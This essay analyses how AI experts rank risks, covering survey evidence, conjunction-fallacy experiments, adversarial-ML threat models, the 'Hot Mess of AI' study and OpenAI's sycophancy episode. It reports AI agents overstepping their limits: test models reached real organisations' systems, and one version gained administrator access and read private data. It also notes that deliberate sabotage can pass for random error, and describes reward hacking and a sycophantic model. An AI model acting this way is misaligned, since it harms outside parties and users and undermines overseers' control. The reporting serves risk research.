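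Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. With sampling error alone, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.40 to −0.05. The gap was larger on whether people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. Of the experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the others, though that 15% is only about four people.

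A few safety researchers may account for much of the pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine averages that Field reports for safety researchers are consistent with a group of seven people. If those seven scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, they could create a correlation of roughly −0.15, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other experts.

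In this sample, concern clearly varies with employer, at least for people who work on safety. The gap between academics and industry employees is too small to mean much, because the industry averages appear to come from only 14 people. The survey also doesn't show that a job changes anyone's views, since people who already fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to apply for an AI safety fellowship.

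The survey also measures familiarity with warnings about AI, which is different from experience with AI systems. Field found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about machine learning. That could mean hands-on work creates a sense of control, or that people who spend their time reading about AI risk have less time to read about machine learning.

### What changed during one evening at Harvard

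Kestin and Soares tried to observe how people's views change as they become more familiar with the arguments. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

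*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers to the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, six lowering them and 54 keeping them the same.

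| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall in worry among self-described experts comes from just two people, so it is weak evidence that expertise reduces worry. The smaller changes among people who already knew the arguments are easier to believe, since they had less to learn from the talk.

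Before the event, familiarity and estimated risk had no significant correlation. This seems to conflict with Field's result, but differences in who chose to attend could have hidden a link. Suppose 60% of people who know the subject are worried, compared with 30% of people who don't. If one in five knowledgeable people attends, whether worried or not, 60% of those attendees will be worried. Newcomers might be less likely to attend an event about human extinction unless they are already worried. If 20% of worried newcomers attend but only 5% of the others, 63% of the newcomers in the audience will be worried, so the strong link in the wider population won't appear among attendees.

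The audience was unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The 2023 question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development, and AI advanced a great deal between then and the talk, but neither difference is likely to explain the whole gap.

The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they thought the speaker wanted them to, although the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people whom the talk had shaken may have decided they hadn't known much before. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but an hour's discussion can make people surer without making them more accurate.

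### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This is plausible. Someone who learns about instrumental convergence may realise that an AI system with a harmless goal could still resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If that argument is sound, experts who don't know it will underestimate the risk, and the others' concern isn't a bias.

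The correlation would look the same if concern came first and led people to read, or if reading persuaded them of a bad argument. People who can name many homeopathic remedies probably trust homeopathy more than most people do, but that isn't evidence that the remedies work. A survey of what people know and fear isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. That requires examining the arguments or checking the predictions that follow from them.

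Field's survey included a small experiment in which each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly overall, but there wasn't enough evidence to conclude that the readings had an effect. Field thinks the experts' views may be hard to shift. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of work in a field.

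AI safety programmes could test this better by surveying everyone who applies for a fellowship, then comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Both groups cared enough to apply, so a difference in concern a year later would more likely come from the fellowship. Following new doctoral students from before they choose a specialism would show whether concern or reading usually comes first.

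Neither study would show whether familiarity distorts a ranking of failure classes. To test for blind spots, researchers could repeat the fault-tree experiment with AI experts. Half would estimate how next year's AI incidents will divide among the seven MIT domains and "other", and half would do the same with three domains missing from the list. With about 64 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

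To separate the effects of availability and a sense of control, an AI company could randomly assign evaluators to work on either fraud or jailbreaks for six months. Everyone would then forecast how often each will cause harm over the next year. Evaluators should give higher forecasts than their colleagues for the failure they worked on if availability matters more, and lower ones if a sense of control does. Comparing both groups' forecasts with the same count of the following year's incidents would show whether the experience had made evaluators' forecasts more or less accurate.

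## Does imagining an attacker distort the ranking?

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to it. An attack is easy to imagine because the criminal's motive, plan and target connect each step to the next. An accident that shuts down a hospital's computers may require several unrelated mistakes that nobody would think to combine. If experts find the story of the attack more convincing, they may rank attacks above accidents even when the two are equally common.

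### How a motive makes a crime seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 171 students about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. The students ranked four possible findings by probability. For half of them, one finding was that Mr. P. had killed an employee. For the other half, that finding included a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. Of the students given no motive, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% of those given the motive.

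The motive should have had the opposite effect, because every killing meant to silence someone is also a killing. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term can't be more than 1, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. If there is a 2% chance that Mr. P. killed an employee, and half of such killings are meant to silence the victim, there is a 1% chance that he killed an employee for that reason. Rating the combination higher than A alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to lead people into this error when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted.

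People make the same mistake when they see both versions side by side. In the best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of these, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. They might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But when another 75 students rated the chance that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% still rated it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller.

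Training in statistics helped more than knowledge of the subject. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version where 82% of undergraduates had made it. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 103 hospital doctors about patients' symptoms. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

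Long scenarios make the problem worse. Suppose an attack needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones worked. The plan has only a 33% chance of succeeding, even though every step sounds likely. Now suppose a system has 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a shutdown. Each fault sounds unlikely, but there is a 63% chance that at least one part causes a shutdown. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by scenarios favours outcomes like the attack over outcomes like the shutdown.

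### What happened with professional forecasters

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability of an outcome in 1983, and others estimated the probability of that outcome together with a possible cause. A group of 245 students answered similar questions. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates.

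| Participants | Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 2.2% | 3.1% |

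The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". But the design doesn't show which group's estimate was less accurate. Reading about an invasion may have alerted forecasters to a possibility they hadn't considered, in which case the other group's estimate of 0.14% was too low. An AI expert who reads a detailed attack scenario might likewise be correcting an oversight. It would be a mistake, though, to raise the estimate for that scenario without raising the estimate for the broader harm by at least as much.

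People also make this error when there is no attacker, as in the questions about earthquakes and oil prices. The invasion raised the estimate by the largest factor, about 3.4, but Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the oil question had a smaller effect because forecasters would have thought of rising prices anyway. These experiments are good evidence that people favour stories with a cause, but much weaker evidence that they favour stories with an attacker.

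The size of the error also depends on how researchers word the question. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Asking for a percentage doesn't eliminate the error, though. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second question.

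### Terrorism and insurance

In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked consumers about hypothetical insurance policies. People were willing to pay more for flight insurance that covered terrorism than for flight insurance that covered death from any cause, even though the broader policy would also pay out after a terrorist attack.

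Naming terrorism may have raised the price just because it was a specific cause. In another of the studies, people offered more for hospital insurance that covered "any disease or accident" than for a policy that covered a hospital stay for any reason. Diseases and accidents involve no attacker, yet naming them had a similar effect.

Fear could also lead people to rank terrorism higher. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. *Terrorism as Coalitional Predation* disputes that this fully explains how people react to terrorism, and suggests that they are specifically alert to violence by hostile groups. If so, imagining an attacker would distort judgment more than imagining an equally detailed accident.

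People who reason well about probability may be less vulnerable to this distortion. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* reports that people who did worse on probability problems, including conjunction problems, tended to see a higher risk from terrorism. This is only a correlation, and AI experts probably have more statistical training than most people.

Insurers made the opposite mistake. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) reports that before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at almost no extra charge and set aside no reserves for it. They did this even though the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had killed six people and caused $725 million in insured damage. The 2001 attacks cost insurers about $40 billion, roughly 55 times as much. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or charged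 very high prices to cover it.

Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that insurers had ignored any event whose probability seemed to fall below some threshold. The higher prices after the 2001 attacks weren't necessarily an overreaction, because insurers had no reliable estimate of the risk and a single attack could bankrupt them by hitting many customers at once. The years before 2001 also show that experts don't always exaggerate threats from attackers, since insurers had already paid claims for terrorist attacks yet still treated terrorism as a negligible risk.

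### How to test AI experts

The surveys by Saeri and colleagues and by O'Donovan and colleagues did not compare hostile and accidental versions of the same harm. Field's experiment varied what AI experts read, but it compared warnings about technology with a neutral article. None of these studies can show whether imagining an attacker raises an AI expert's estimate.

A better test would randomly divide experts into three groups. The first would estimate the chance that an AI-related failure shuts down a large hospital's computers for three days next year. The second would estimate the chance that this happens because an extortion gang uses an AI agent to break in, and the third would estimate the chance that it happens because an AI coding tool introduces a fault. Neither detailed version can be more probable than the plain one. If experts overestimated both by about the same amount, the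 added detail would be responsible. If they overestimated only the gang's attack, imagining an attacker would be the more likely explanation, as long as experts think the two causes are about equally common.

### Do AI experts picture the wrong attackers?

Attackers cause a large share of recorded AI harm, so experts have reason to worry about them in general. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tags 51% of incidents in its tracker as intentional. News coverage probably inflates this figure, but the bias would have to be strong for attackers to be unimportant. If only a quarter of AI harms were intentional, an intentional harm would have to be about three times as likely as any other to enter the tracker to produce the 51% figure.

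Experts may still concentrate on the wrong kind of attacker. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, attacks on AI systems made up 6% of researchers' risk statements but about 1% of incidents, while fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents. Researchers wrote about all forms of misuse roughly three times as often as attacks on AI systems, but in the incident data misuse was about 22 times as common as those attacks. The figure of 22 is rough because it depends on only about nine attacks.

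The two kinds of attacker call for different defences. Someone who attacks a model tries to make it malfunction, for example by altering an image so that a content filter misses it. A scammer who clones a voice wants the model to work as its developer intended, so making the model harder to fool would not stop the scam.

Researchers in machine-learning security have argued about realistic attackers for years. Much of their work concerns adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a model err. The usual test measures how many of these inputs a model still classifies correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how this test applies to real deployments. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already proposed that anyone who studies an attack for security reasons should, at minimum, give one convincing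 example of a real system and an attacker with a reason to attack it that way.

In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, but cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. These organisations may have been neglecting a serious danger, or they may have seen too few attacks to care.

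Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) favoured the second explanation in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would affect a model's output, so an attacker who can compute it knows which changes will do the most damage. Computing it directly requires access to the inside of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that this was why security teams hadn't prioritised defences against sophisticated ones.

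Later papers mostly make a narrower version of the same complaint. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model alone, although in practice it is one part of a larger system. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many attacks are too unlikely to justify making the model more robust, or are easier to stop by other means. They also identify cases where a robust model is necessary and accept that laboratory attacks can teach researchers how models work.

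*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. An outsider normally can't see the detection model's gradients or send it test queries. Network data also has to follow strict rules, so an attacker can't change one feature without affecting others. The paper describes blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, as more practical.

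The complaint is weaker for chatbots and AI agents. Anyone can send a chatbot thousands of messages, and an attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need gradients or even much technical skill.

Researchers who study unrealistic attacks may not believe that these attacks are common. Adversarial examples are easy to generate and score, so they suit academic papers whether or not criminals use them. The number of papers on them is therefore poor evidence that imagining a clever attacker has distorted anyone's view of the risk. It is better evidence that researchers have spent too little time on the simpler attacks that people suffer.

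### A hostile AI or a "hot mess"?

The adversary may also be the AI system itself. In a common scenario in AI safety, a highly capable system acquires a goal its developers didn't intend and seizes power to achieve it. This scenario has the features of a convincing story, because the system has a motive and every step serves that motive. Rao and colleagues found that AI systems pursuing their own goals make up less than 1% of the incidents recorded so far and less than 1% of developers' risk mentions.

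Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced models are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The study, which came largely from researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30. It then divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

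Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI system would behave in risky situations. Models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. These questions tended to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

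Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means that their aim at the right point improved sooner than their ability to follow a steady path to it.

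Averaging several answers reduced variance about as much as theory predicts, so an average of 32 answers had roughly 1/32 of the variance of a single answer. This works for exam questions but often not for actions, because an AI agent can't, for example, send a payment 32 times and keep the average.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results give this view some support, but occasional sabotage can look like an accident on their measure, error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a model passes a pass-or-fail software test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. A model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in ten and passed the rest would score 0.9, the same as a model that failed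 one attempt in ten at random.

The experiments also leave out flawed training objectives, an important source of hostile goals. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives for their tasks had no serious flaws. They worry that bias would dominate as models improve where developers do reward the wrong thing. They therefore call for more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They also tested models from 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

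*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) accepts that errors vary more on complex tasks but rejects the conclusions about governance. The method needs a known correct answer, so it can't be used for open-ended work where nobody has one. Kinne is most concerned about "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers stay consistent with one another but gradually become less accurate. Such a model could keep passing its routine checks as organisations came to depend on it.

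This criticism is right about open-ended work, but the method could detect drift if researchers had up-to-date correct answers, because a consistent drift away from them would appear as bias. Kinne also describes the paper as favouring accident prevention over work on misaligned goals, but the paper calls for more research on badly specified goals. Kinne has a commercial interest as the founder of a company with a method for detecting epistemic drift.

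The paper gives experts good reason to take erratic failures seriously when they picture an AI disaster. But it doesn't justify ranking a hostile AI low, because a rare but deliberate failure could do most of the damage and the experiments weren't designed to find one.

### Attackers adapt

Past incidents are a worse guide to attacks than to accidents, because attackers respond to defences and to how difficult or expensive an attack is. A faulty sensor doesn't fail more often just because a company stops checking it, but a criminal who learns that nobody is checking may take advantage. A type of attack can therefore be rare only because attackers currently have an easier option.

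Suppose a voice-cloning scam costs $100 to attempt and has a 1% chance of earning $50,000, for an expected profit of $400. Suppose also that breaking into a company's network costs $20,000 in expert labour and has a 10% chance of earning $100,000, for an expected loss of $10,000. Criminals who care only about money will choose the scam, and an incident database will contain scams and no break-ins. If an AI agent reduces the cost of a break-in to $500, its expected profit becomes $9,500, and the old record is almost useless for predicting what criminals will do next.

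A similar fall in cost may be under way. AI models became much better at hacking during 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests these models. Success in a test doesn't show how often real attacks would succeed. But the improvement is a strong reason not to judge the risk of technical attacks in 2027 by how few there were in 2024.

The argument that attackers adapt applies to ordinary criminals too. They have had years to try sophisticated attacks on AI models and have mostly used AI to deceive people, presumably because that pays better for less effort. Easier hacking may lead some of them to break into networks, while better voice cloning may keep others in fraud. An expert who knows that attackers adapt still can't tell which effect will be larger.

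Experts can't justify an arbitrarily high estimate by imagining an attacker. An expert who expects criminals to switch to AI-assisted break-ins should say roughly how many to expect and by when. If fraud investigators and security companies then find few break-ins despite looking for them, the expert should lower the estimate instead of saying that the attackers need more time.

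## Why do rankings lag when AI is used in new ways?

Ordinary users, not just criminals, find new uses for AI. Many people first treated ChatGPT as a better search engine, and by 2025 some were confiding in it as they would in a therapist or friend. Safety tests designed for a search engine don't check whether users are becoming dependent on the chatbot.

### From a new use to a new test

A new use of AI usually goes through six stages before its harms affect which models a company releases. People start using AI in a new way, and it harms some of them. Someone reports the harm, and experts define a category for it. Developers then build a test, and the company makes passing it a condition of release. The order can vary, because researchers sometimes name a danger before it hurts anyone.

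Reporting alone can take a year or more. In his roundup for May to July 2026, Atherton grouped 11 new database entries under chatbots and personal risks such as self-harm and violence. At least eight of them concern events from 2025 or earlier, including a suicide attempt in March 2025 by a man whose delusions GPT-4o had allegedly reinforced. At least eight of the 11 entries on AI agents and cybersecurity, however, concern events from 2026.

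A company may notice quickly that someone has attacked its network, whereas harm from a chatbot can stay private until a family sues. But Atherton was also working through older chatbot cases at the time, so part of the difference comes from his research schedule.

### A simple model of slow updating

A team's estimate can be out of date even after good data arrive. Suppose a failure class jumps from 2% to 12% of all harm, and the team moves its estimate 30% of the way to the new figure each year:

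new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (12% − old estimate)

The estimate is 5.0% after one year, 7.1% after two and 8.6% after three. After *n* years, the remaining gap is 10 × 0.7^n percentage points, so it halves about every two years. The team needs seven years to come within one point of the truth. If the class's share instead keeps growing by two points every year, the team's estimate stays about 4.7 points too low.

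Gradual updating makes sense when data are noisy. The AI Incident Database has 362 incidents for 2025, so a class with a 2% share would have about seven. Chance alone would raise that count to 11 or more about one year in ten, so a team that reacted strongly would often be reacting to noise. Chance would almost never raise it to about 43, a 12% share. A team that still moved its estimate only 30% of the way toward 12% would need another reason for caution, such as a sudden change in news coverage.

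This model describes opinions better than it describes release tests. A company either has a test for a failure or doesn't, so a danger that its staff know about may have no effect on releases for years and then a large effect all at once.

### How recorded harm has changed

The mix of reported incidents has changed quickly enough for these delays to matter. In MIT's tracker, the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and so did the share that someone caused on purpose. The share due to systems that lacked ability or robustness fell. Incidents involving systems that generate images, voices or video have become much more common since 2022 and now make up about half of those reported.

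Before 2023, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in incident reports. Booth found that reports of deepfake video have since outnumbered those for all three combined. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. Incidents arising from how people interact with AI, including delusions linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025.

A type of failure can make up a smaller share of incidents without becoming rarer. The database's total rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, so a type with 70 incidents in both years would have fallen from 30% of the total to 19%.

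Atherton's groups for May to July provide the most detailed data for 2026. Of 148 new entries, 27 (18%) involved scams and impersonation, 25 involved political influence, and 11 (7%) involved chatbots and personal risks. The chatbot group's share is well above the 2% that Rao and colleagues found for human–computer interaction up to January 2025, but the group includes cases in which people allegedly used ChatGPT to plan attacks. Atherton also warns that the groups partly reflect what editors chose to research.

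By mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828, up 210 from the end of the July batch about three and a half months earlier.

### How people's use of ChatGPT changed

Researchers can sometimes see a new use before it appears in incident data. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used a neural network to find recurring topics, then fitted each topic with a trend line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases.

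Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it both began to rise when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That doesn't prove the model caused the rise, because OpenAI released other features around the same time, including memory of past conversations. Reddit users also tend to be younger and more often male than the general population.

Dai and colleagues then built a monitoring method that raises an alert when a topic grows well beyond its earlier average. When they ran it on the old posts, it detected the rise in emotional use by October 2024, six months before the problem became widely known. But they already knew that emotional use had become a problem. A team working in 2024 might have tracked other topics or dismissed the alert.

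Counting messages would have made emotional use look unimportant, because OpenAI had reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints on the forum (30%) involved emotional engagement. These complaints show how attached some users had become, but they don't measure how many were harmed.

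### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, and OpenAI thinks this signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

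Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In a small trial comparing the new version with the old one, users seemed to like the update. However, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

People at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests used before release measured it. Some of the company's researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the update because it trusted the good test results, even though testers were uneasy.

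Users complained at once, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later. It said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block future releases, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than it described.

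### The new tests of October 2025

OpenAI took another six months to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the process. Staff map the possible harms and start to measure them, then ask outside clinicians to review the definitions. They then retrain the model and measure again.

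OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first scores. A language model judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policies, and a score of 1 means none did. The table includes two older tests for comparison.

| Test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273* | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.976 |
| Self-harm (intent) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
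| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The stars mark tests that didn't exist when OpenAI released the August model. The company ran them afterwards, so those scores played no part in the release decision.

OpenAI built the new tests around hard cases that its existing models handled badly, so a score of 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers in 73% of real conversations about mental health. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the improvement. If the old model failed some cases partly by bad luck, it would probably do better on a second attempt without any changes.

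The automated scores imply that failures fell by 95% for emotional reliance and 90% for mental health, but clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found only 42% and 39% fewer undesirable answers. This comparison should have favoured the new model, because OpenAI had already described the August version of GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o in both areas. However, the clinicians may have judged different conversations, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The model probably improved, though by less than the automated scores suggest.

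It is also unclear whether a bad score would stop a release. Neither document gives a minimum score that a new model must reach.

### Ignorance or inertia?

A ranking may lag because experts don't know about a failure, or because they know about it but don't act. The dates for emotional reliance suggest that OpenAI knew about the problem for most of its delay but didn't act on it.

| Stage | What happened | Date |
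|---|---|---|
| New use | Reddit posts about therapy and attachment begin to rise | May 2024 |
| Category | OpenAI names emotional reliance as a risk to study | August 2024 |
| Warnings from users | People email OpenAI's leaders about strange, intense conversations | March 2025 |
| Test | OpenAI publishes its first scores | October 2025 |
| Condition of release | The test joins the baseline set, without a published pass mark | October 2025 |

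About 17 months passed between the rise in emotional use and the first published scores. OpenAI had named the risk about 14 months before those scores appeared. In GPT-4o's system card, a safety document, OpenAI noted that testers had used phrases such as "This is our last day together" and said it intended to study emotional reliance further.

Some employees had worried about the problem much earlier. In 2020, the companion app Replika used an OpenAI language model, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff argued about whether to allow this. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

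Researchers outside OpenAI had also put overreliance on their lists before incidents rose. A longer list wouldn't have helped much, because nobody had to create tests for the dangers listed.

Ignorance still contributed to the delay. The system card had suggested that GPT-4o's humanlike voice might increase attachment. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study with 981 people. To the researchers' surprise, voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

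OpenAI also had little idea how often disturbing conversations happened. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in distress. The company later wrote that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. It knew users might come to rely on ChatGPT emotionally, but it hadn't measured how common or harmful this was.

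It was also reasonable to deal with some harms first. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company's early safeguards prioritized acute self-harm. A suicidal user may need help immediately, while emotional reliance can develop over months. This justifies ranking emotional reliance lower, but it is a weaker reason for not testing for it at all.

### Did commercial pressure cause the delay?

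OpenAI may have understood the risk and released the update anyway because it was good for business. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried the sycophantic version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of success. OpenAI confirmed in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it tracked daily, weekly and monthly returns, but denied that it was trying to hold people's attention.

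The replacement the company chose also fits this explanation. It restored the version from March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

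Other decisions by OpenAI are harder to explain as attempts to increase use. It withdrew the April update within days and later made GPT-5 less validating, even though some users found it cold. It also decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests. Retiring it probably reduced use very little, since only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to Fortune (2026).

Commercial pressure is a good explanation for why OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts, but a weaker one for why it had no test for sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor that also sells a chatbot, had developed such a test in 2022, three years earlier. This shows that a commercial company could measure the problem, though not that the test kept Anthropic's own chatbot from flattering people.

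If companies neglected only the failures that make them money, they would deal quickly with new failures that don't. Recent incidents with AI agents are a rough check on this, because no company profits when its model breaks into a stranger's computer during a test.

### AI agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found that three models had compromised three organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

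Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. Anthropic already knew that its models might behave this way and had described both faults in earlier system cards. As with emotional reliance at OpenAI, identifying the problem hadn't led to adequate protection against it.

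The harm also took months to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January 2026, which the July review missed and the company found in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model also read one person's private information and stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

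Anthropic earned nothing from these break-ins, so a desire for more users can't explain why the company missed them. Commercial pressure might still have contributed if Anthropic was testing models too quickly to check each environment properly.

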